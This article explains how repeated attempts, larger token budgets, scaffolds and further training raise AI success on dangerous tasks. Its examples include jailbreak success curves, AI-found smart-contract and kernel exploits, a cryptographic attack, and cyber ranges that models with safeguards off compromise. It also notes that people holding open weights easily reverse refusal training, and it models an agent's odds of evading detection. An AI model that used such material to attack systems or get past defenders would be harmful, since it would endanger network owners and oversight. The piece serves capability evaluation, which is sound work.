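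Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct, whether or not a user could have picked out the correct one. On the software faults, it rose from 15.9% to 56%, when the best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, and Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. However, the eight Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because their training data contained less code.

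The gains are large, but much smaller than they would be if every problem had the average success rate. With a 0.02% chance of solving each programming problem per attempt, Gemma-2B would have solved about 86% of them after 10,000 attempts at each, instead of 7.1%. Most of the problems must have had much lower success rates, or rates of zero.

Brown and colleagues found that a power law often described the logarithm of coverage well, though the fit was poor in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. This was puzzling because the formula for a single task implies that failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed from the data that failure did fall exponentially on each problem. They proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears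 in the average across problems if and only if the distribution of success rates is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. The Beta distribution is one example, with b = α.

The explanation also accounts for an exception in data on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests followed a power law for most models, but attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every request eventually worked on that model, so no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the rise in the average success rate. The same mathematics therefore applies to both a model's tendency to refuse and its ability.

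Repeated attempts can also change how models compare. On the software faults, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of problems for about $11 in total, while single attempts solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports results on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Tmax-9B, a small model, solved 84% of one set within 32 attempts, while the much stronger GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% in one attempt. With equal numbers of attempts, GLM-5.2 stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 17.7 percentage points at one attempt to 8.0 at 32.

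### Predicting results beyond the attempts made

A laboratory that runs 16 attempts per task may want to predict the results of 1,000. One method is to plot success against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows several faults in this method. The points come from the same data, so their errors are correlated, and a power law may appear only at numbers of attempts much larger than those tested. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each task and use it to calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They also give more of the attempts to the hardest tasks, because those tasks determine the result when k is large. On the data they tried, their predictions came much closer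 than the straight line to the results of 10,000 attempts.

But the Beta distribution is itself an assumption, and the data may not be able to confirm it. With one attempt per task, an evaluator learns only the average success rate, so the two models that score 1% would look alike even on an unlimited number of similar tasks. With two attempts per task, the evaluator also learns how often both attempts succeed, which distinguishes those two models but not every pair of models. Singh and Singh (2026) prove more generally, in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, that apart from special cases, n attempts per task do not determine pass@k for any k greater than n, however many tasks there are.

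Singh and Singh then measured how much this matters, using four sets of results from Brown and colleagues' data. They asked how well an evaluator with unlimited tasks of the same kind, but only 16 attempts at each, could estimate the failure rate after 1,000 attempts. Depending on the set, the highest failure rate consistent with the data was from 1.5 to over 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per task, the range of possible rates narrowed to about 3% for the two MATH sets, so a moderate number of attempts is sometimes enough.

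A fitted curve can still miss a single hard task. In the GSM8K results, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every problem but one in more than 20% of attempts. It solved the other in 13 of 10,000 attempts, and that problem accounted for nearly all the failures that remained after 1,000 attempts. In one of Singh and Singh's analyses, the Beta method predicted a failure rate at least 85 times too low.

The best way to spend a testing budget therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Testing more tasks gives a better estimate of a model's average score than making more attempts at each task. Bay and Yearick estimate from the same data that 10,000 attempts at one problem are about as informative about the average as one attempt at each of two problems. An evaluator who wants to know what a model would do in many attempts has no general substitute for running them.

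### When attempts share their errors

The calculations so far treat attempts at the same task as independent. This is close to true when each attempt starts fresh and the software samples new output. Bay and Yearick examined five sessions in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. The success rate on each problem hardly changed between sessions, and the remaining correlation was about 0.0007.

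Agents have more ways to repeat a mistake. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists things that attempts may share, including stored results, retrieved documents and the earlier part of a conversation. If one attempt changes the system under test, the next attempt faces a different task, so Li and colleagues reset every database between attempts. *UpSkill* (2026) adds that near-deterministic sampling can produce almost the same output every time, in which case a hundred attempts are only slightly more likely to succeed than one.

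Suppose an agent looks up a description of the target network once per session. Half the time the description is out of date and every attempt in that session fails. Otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate is 1%, so 100 attempts in 100 separate sessions have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If all 100 attempts take place in one session, that chance falls to 43%, and even unlimited attempts in that session would not raise it above 50%. The same calculation applies to a test in which half the tasks have a 2% success rate and half have a rate of zero. It also applies when an evaluator thinks a model's success rate is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, and so should expect a 43% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

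Statisticians often summarise shared errors with an effective number of attempts:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of any two attempts. In the example, ρ is only about 0.01, yet 100 attempts in one session count as 50. A tiny correlation matters a great deal when successes are rare. Bay and Yearick show that the formula is exact for the precision of an estimated success rate, but it is only a rough guide to the chance of at least one success. Putting 50 attempts into the original formula gives 39%, against a true figure of 43%. For unlimited attempts it gives 63%, although the true limit is 50%.

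An attacker can also benefit when each attempt depends on earlier ones. Someone who guesses a four-digit code at random 10,000 times has a 63% chance of finding it, because some guesses repeat, but is certain to find it by never repeating a guess. Brown and colleagues kept their attempts separate and suggested that letting a model see its earlier attempts might improve the results. Kazdan and colleagues' predictions also exclude methods that learn from failure. A skilled operator would probably read the record of each failed intrusion and correct what went wrong. If that raised the success rate by one percentage point after every failure, starting from 1%, the chance of success within ten attempts would be 43%, compared with 9.6% if the rate stayed at 1%.

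## When does one success in many attempts matter?

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will probably succeed at least once in 100. An attacker gains from this only if they have the resources for 100 attempts, are not stopped by the failures and can tell which attempt succeeded.

Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, are a nearly ideal target for an attacker. In October 2025, Anthropic ran agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694. That covered the $3,476 cost of the GPT-5 runs, even though more than 99.9% of the contracts yielded nothing. An attacker can test on a private copy of the blockchain whether an exploit takes the money, so nobody has to read through the failures.

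In other tasks, one success in many attempts matters much less, because attempts are slow and expensive or because the user can't recognize the success. If each attempt at a laboratory procedure takes a month and uses $10,000 of materials, then at a 1% success rate, one success would take 100 attempts on average, or a million dollars and more than eight years. If a novice asks a model for technical instructions 100 times and gets 100 plausible documents, only one of which is right, the novice is no better off than after asking once unless they can tell which one it is.

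A failure can also alert a defender. Let p be the per-attempt success rate and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker locked out for good. Each attempt ends in success, with probability p, in a lockout, with probability (1 − p)d, or in another try. The chance of ever succeeding is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

A model that takes over a network in 2% of attempts will almost certainly succeed eventually if it can keep trying after every failure. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, the model's chance of ever succeeding falls to 17%, and if each has a 50% chance, it falls to about 4%. We can't tell which of these cases applies from the success rate on a simulated network without defenders.

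### The expected cost of a success

Let c be the cost of one attempt and E the expected cost of getting one success. The attacker pays c and, with probability 1 − p, is back at the start. So E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives

E = c / p

The GPT-5 scan cost about $1.22 per contract and found a flaw in 2 of 2,849 contracts. Each find therefore cost about $1,738 and brought in $1,847 on average. Halving the price of an attempt reduces the cost of a success as much as doubling the success rate does, so a dangerous task can become affordable without any improvement in the model.

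The formula gives an average, so an attacker with exactly c/p to spend may still fail. It also assumes that p is above zero, which may be false for an attacker who wants to rob one particular contract. If that contract has no flaw, no budget is enough. This matters less to someone scanning thousands of contracts, because any flawed one will do.

Checking adds to the cost. Suppose each attempt produces a correct report with probability p and a false one with probability f, and checking a report costs v. The expected cost of a confirmed success is then

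c/p + v(1 + f/p)

The ratio f/p is the number of false reports for each correct one. False reports hardly matter if the check is automatic, because v is then close to zero, but v may be the largest part of the total cost if an expert has to do the checking.

### Heelan's hundred runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) describes testing OpenAI's o3 model on a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code and asked it to look for that type of flaw without tools or a scaffold. In the prompt, Heelan urged it to report nothing rather than something false.

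In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and made 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, so at least one count is slightly off.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw 3 times in 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. On average, o3 produces one correct report every 12.5 runs, and the reader has to check 4.5 reports to find it. The 66 misses used only computing time. If each check took an expert half an hour, finding a correct report would take a little over two hours.

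Heelan then made the task harder by giving the model about 12,000 lines covering all of the server's commands, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But while reading the other reports, Heelan came across a similar flaw that nobody had known about. Heelan put the ratio of real to false reports at about 1 to 50. At half an hour per report, that is more than 25 hours of reading for each real one. Heelan told a reader that it doesn't matter if 99% of the output is nonsense, as long as there is some way to verify it.

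Readers can also overlook a success. The obvious fix for the known flaw, which Heelan had proposed, wouldn't fully work, and some of o3's reports included this point. Heelan noticed it only when going back to them later, and wasn't sure a first reading would have been diligent enough to catch it with so many false reports to go through.

A working exploit is easier to recognise than a correct bug report. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a later experiment by Heelan in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to exploit a flaw in a JavaScript interpreter. Each exploit had a concrete goal, such as writing a file, so software could check whether it had worked. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved all six. Heise online's *AI and Security* reports Heelan's conclusion that the number of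 tokens a group can process over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, would come to limit its hacking ability. Anthropic has since found that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it evaluated on three tests of exploit writing.

### When the check makes mistakes

Now suppose the check sometimes passes wrong results. Each attempt has probability p of producing a right result that passes and probability q of producing a wrong result that passes. If the attacker uses the first result that passes, the chance that it is right is p/(p + q). If p is 1% and q is 4%, that chance is 20%, and allowing more attempts doesn't raise it.

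Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming problems. They used a standard set of tests as the check and a much larger set to identify the correct programs. Each model gained one point for a correct program and lost between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed the check. With a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even assuming free computation. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems more of the programs that pass are wrong. For weak models with a high penalty, the best number of attempts could be zero.

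Proof checkers are an exception, because a proof that passes is correct. Elsewhere, an attacker can make checks more reliable by putting more resources into them. *NOVA* (2026) models the false-positive rate as falling by a power law with the computation used for each check, and concludes that checking deserves more effort when genuine discoveries are rarer.

### One attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest key size, the attack reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger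 keys remain impractical to break.

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage costs. The one researcher who oversaw the work had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography. The human input was mostly project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

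Failed attempts did not hinder the search for an attack, because HAWK's design was public and no defender could notice them. The attack also runs from start to finish, so anyone can test it. HAWK's designers helped verify it (The Hacker News, 2026) and then withdrew the scheme (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). One success was enough because others can reuse the method on any HAWK key.

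The $100,000 is the cost of a project that worked, and we can't tell from it how many similar projects would fail. If one in ten succeeded, the expected cost of a success would be about $1 million, which is still a small sum for a government.

For a similar sum, the same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The improved attack needs far too much data to run, so people had to check the reasoning. The model took a week to find the improvement, and two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

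### Ability or lucky guessing

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it may have a rare but real ability, or it may have guessed. Researchers have argued about this mainly in connection with reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training adjusts its weights to make successful outputs more likely. The model before this training is called the base model.

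*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and even left models unable to solve some problems they could solve before. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

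One success in many attempts may be a lucky guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, where a base model solved every problem at least once within 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among 30 answers would find the right one within 128 attempts about 99% of the time. The paper proposes reporting G(τ), the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. It also proves that pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is an average of G(τ) over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 1 all thresholds have equal weight, but at k = 100, 63% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%.

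The trained models were more reliable than the starting model. On five kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problem, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four-fifths. For the best of the trained models, those figures were 33.6% and 23.3%.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Their programming results showed the same crossover, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

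Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model outperformed its base model on two sets of competition problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was small on easier tests, and training brought no improvement on a test that included many physics problems. A small language model judged the reasoning, so its errors may have affected the result, despite several verdicts per solution and some checks by hand.

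Another reply is that the training was too short or gave too little feedback. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model on programming puzzles in an invented language. At the start, the model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

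Results from 2026 support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved every one within 64 attempts. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained model improved results at both 1 and 32 attempts. When researchers first trained that model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered its results at 32 attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chess models and found that training strengthened moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, training could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

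Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of training depends on the starting model. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, training mostly makes them more common. If it can do every step but almost never combines them, training can teach it to do so, provided that some attempts succeed or the model gets extra help. If it can't do the steps, it needs to learn them some other way first. This account fits the conflicting results better than either original position does.

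Guessing can't explain much of the pattern in agents, because they have to take a series of correct actions. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models, each in a simple scaffold, with their finished versions. On a simulated shopping site, the largest Gemma 4 base model solved over 85% of tasks within 128 attempts, against 56% for the finished model, and it was ahead from about the third attempt. The finished model was more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks on every attempt, while the base model solved none of them every time.

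If an attacker can reliably check whether an exploit works, a lucky one is as useful as a well-reasoned one. But rare successes at tasks such as network intrusion are unlikely to be luck, and further training might make them common. The results on agents suggest that tests of a finished model can understate what someone with the base model's weights and a large budget could do.

### Choosing the number of attempts

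The right number of attempts for a safety test depends on what would stop a real attacker from trying again.

| Kind of task | What limits the attacker | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Searching privately for a flaw, with a reliable check | Money and computing time | Success within as many attempts as the budget allows, possibly thousands |
| Attacking any of many similar targets | Whether it pays | Expected cost per success, compared with the gain |
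| Breaking into a closely watched network | Detection | Success within the few attempts likely before a lockout |
| A procedure that uses up scarce materials | Supplies and time | Success within the number of batches the attacker can afford |
| Following instructions the user can't check | Not knowing which are right | Per-attempt success rate |
| An operation in which one mistake is fatal | Any single failure | Success in all k attempts |

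Under the conditions in the last row, a model that seems reliable can look weak. If an agent has a 99% chance of avoiding detection on each action and the risks are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 actions undetected.

Many attacks combine several of these tasks. An intruder might look for a working exploit on a private copy of the target's software, where failures matter little, and only then attack the real network. Suppose the model finds a working exploit in 1% of independent attempts, and a tested exploit then works on the real network 90% of the time. A test that allowed one attempt at the whole attack would show a 0.9% success rate. An attacker who could make 500 private attempts before the single real one would succeed about 89% of the time.

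## How much do tools, computing budget and further training raise success?

An attacker can spend money on improving each attempt as well as on making more attempts. If a better scaffold raises a model's success rate from 2% to 10%, the expected number of runs per success falls from 50 to 10. The improvement also helps when a single failure would alert the defenders and make further attempts useless. Some elicitation methods help a model use what it learned in training, while others supply knowledge or skills it lacked.

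### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Changing the prompt is the cheapest way to raise a model's success rate, because it needs no training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the methods known at the time. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 with a few solved examples in its prompt outperformed the full 175-billion-weight model with no examples. A few examples can't teach a model to understand English, so they must have drawn out an ability it already had. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning also gives the model more computation for each question, because the model writes down intermediate results and then builds on them.

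Tools can do things that the model can't. Toolformer, a smaller model than the full GPT-3, learned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a translation system. It beat the full GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. The calculator did the sums, but the model had to recognise when to use it and what to enter. Access to a tool isn't always enough, since Toolformer was not significantly better at translation even with the translation system.

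Scaffolds often help a model work on a task for longer. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long run eventually exceeds that limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a scaffold that replaces the older part of the record with the model's own summary whenever the text exceeds 130,000 tokens. The summary gives the model no new information, but without it the model could not work on one task for millions of tokens.

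### Selection, feedback and further training

Generating many answers and selecting one can raise success, provided at least one of them is correct. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a model wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a copy trained to judge solutions picked one. This improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would have, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

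Feedback can still help, because the model can use it to try something different. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the extra submissions raised success by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and by 25.2 points when software marked each answer right or wrong. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because a run counted as a success if any answer was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. An attacker who can test exploits privately also learns whether each attempt worked.

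Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data, changes the model's weights, so it can add abilities. For example, a small model can learn from a larger one's detailed explanations. But some fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what is already available. To create WebGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. This took roughly 0.01% of the computing used in the original training. That is too little data to teach the model much about the world, but it was enough to teach it to look things up. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people can afford it than could afford to train a leading model.

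Evaluators also test models with their refusals reduced or other safeguards switched off. This mainly changes how often the model tries. In the earlier example of 100 intrusion runs, removing the refusals would raise the success rate from 2% to about 3.3%. The higher figure is the relevant one for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

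### Measuring improvements in training computation

It is hard to compare a tool that helps with arithmetic to a prompt that helps with logic, because the two affect different tests. Davidson and colleagues proposed to express each improvement as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained as efficiently as possible with computation C scores p, and an enhancement raises its score to p*. If an unenhanced model would need computation C′ to score p*, the compute-equivalent gain is

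C′ / C

On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, the version of Google's PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better with step-by-step prompting than the version with 540 billion weights did without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the training computation was proportional to the number of weights, and the larger model used about 9 times as much (540/62). Step-by-step prompting therefore helped more than a ninefold increase in training computation, but each answer took up to ten times as much computation to produce. That is worthwhile for someone with a few important questions, but less so for a company that answers millions a day.

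Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 5 for most of the enhancements they examined, and above 20 for many. They relied on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gain also depends on the test. Toolformer's gain was more than 20 for arithmetic but 1, meaning no improvement, for translation. If a model can't do a task at all without a scaffold, there may be no C′ to calculate. This limitation is serious for dangerous capabilities, because a scaffold that lets a model operate a computer makes whole categories of harmful action possible.

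The individual estimates are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues themselves found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same idea to the whole field. It estimates that effective computation in initial training grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold with later enhancements included, so the enhancements contribute a factor of about three. An evaluator can't use an average like this to predict how much a particular scaffold would help with a particular attack. McFadyen and colleagues instead recommend plotting a model's success against the computation it uses during the task.

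### Larger token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, more tokens than published tests usually allow:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
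| TerminalBench (tasks done by typing commands) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. By this measure, the gain on TerminalBench was nearly as large as the one on FrontierMath. Its raw gain looks small because the budget grew by only 37%. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures are based on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

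AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports hacking tests by the institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The models had token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of the tasks. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Even with the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average.

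AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That would be an average gain of 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If the trend continued, a 50% success rate would take about 650 million tokens.

The same 50 million tokens could be split into 25 separate runs of 2 million. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, much better than the single long run. But if the 5% is an average over tasks that the model either always or never solves, the extra runs add nothing. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several runs worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks in a persistent environment, such as a computer system. A network intrusion is a task of this second kind, because each new run has to break into the first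 machine again before it can reach the second.

### Time horizons

One popular measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability. Task length means the time a human expert would need, which may be very different from the time the model takes. METR estimates time horizons for software engineering, and AISI estimates them for hacking.

Researchers can estimate a horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths:

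P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

P is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the length at which P is 50%, and a determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula from earlier, with the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty. P is 80% when (t/h)^a equals 1/4. If a is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. If a is 0.5, the 80% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon.

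The same curve gives that model a 2% chance of success on tasks that would take an expert 196 hours, or about five working weeks. The curve was fitted to tasks of a few hours, so it is weak evidence about tasks that long. But an attacker who can easily retry may care more about long tasks with a low chance of success than about the 80% horizon.

Horizons depend heavily on the token budget. In AISI's tests of the best recent models, the 80% horizon for hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set was 12 hours. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5 million tokens.

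Progress also appears faster with a larger budget. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own estimate for hacking, made in February 2026 with 2.5 million tokens per task, was 4.7 months. For models released in the year before *More compute, more capability* was published, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so the doubling time was more than a third shorter.

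### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Cyber ranges test longer operations than these single tasks. None of the models AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens might have concluded that the models couldn't complete the attack.

In the April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens and expected it to get further with more tokens. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer version that finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts levelled off within the budget, but at a high number of steps.

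Other models stopped much earlier. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI had made no special effort to improve its performance. A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than GLM-5.2, and the extra runs would help only if some of them got past the point where the model usually fails.

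AISI then built harder ranges. In December it published the results for the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In "The Last Ones", the designers had planted a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find and exploit a route that nobody planted.

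AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the testing infrastructure ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models' cyber capabilities.

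Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 74% or more. This is very strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably take over this network from this starting position. It is less clear how far the result extends to real companies. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the test network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The smaller size could have made the attack harder, because there were fewer ways in, or easier, because there was less to search.

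A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold. Starting access can matter a great deal. In a separate test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, described in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos was the only model that could break in without a stolen employee credential. AISI plans to test Zero Energy separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

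The test could also underestimate what the models can do because they had no internet access. AISI treats the results as a minimum, and Thesis9 reports AISI's view that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Smooth curves, plateaus and jumps

Smooth curves for whole sets of tasks can hide sudden changes on individual tasks. To draw their curves, McFadyen and colleagues generally scored each run 0 until the model first solved the task and 1 from then on, and averaged the scores over all runs. Suppose a set has ten tasks, which need 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 million tokens. The average score rises by ten percentage points with every doubling of the budget, although success on each task goes from never to always. Something similar seems to happen in practice. In AISI's data, the smallest number of tokens that any agent needed for a task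 grew roughly in proportion to the time a human would take, so a larger budget lets agents solve longer tasks.

A yes-or-no answer can be nearly right for a single task if it states the token budget. For example, a model might be able to finish a certain attack with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. For hacking in general, the success rate rises steadily with the budget, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a budget.

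A curve that levels off at a low success rate is better evidence that a model cannot do a task. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if the last doubling of the token budget added less than about 0.3 percentage points. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on "The Last Ones", probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. But time limits, caps on the number of actions or poor handling of long records can also flatten a curve. A plateau shows that more tokens won't help much in that scaffold, but a better scaffold might still raise the success rate.

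Jumps in success between models seem to best fit the view that a model either has a capability or lacks it. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and both Astra models always succeeded. But Sol still showed skill in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where it solved all 22 medium and hard problems in one set at least once, as well as 7 of 11 longer scenarios.

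Long chains of steps can turn gradual improvement into a jump. Suppose an intrusion has 32 steps, the model has the same independent chance of completing each one, and any failure ends the run. The chance of completing the whole intrusion is then the chance per step raised to the power of 32:

| Success on each step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
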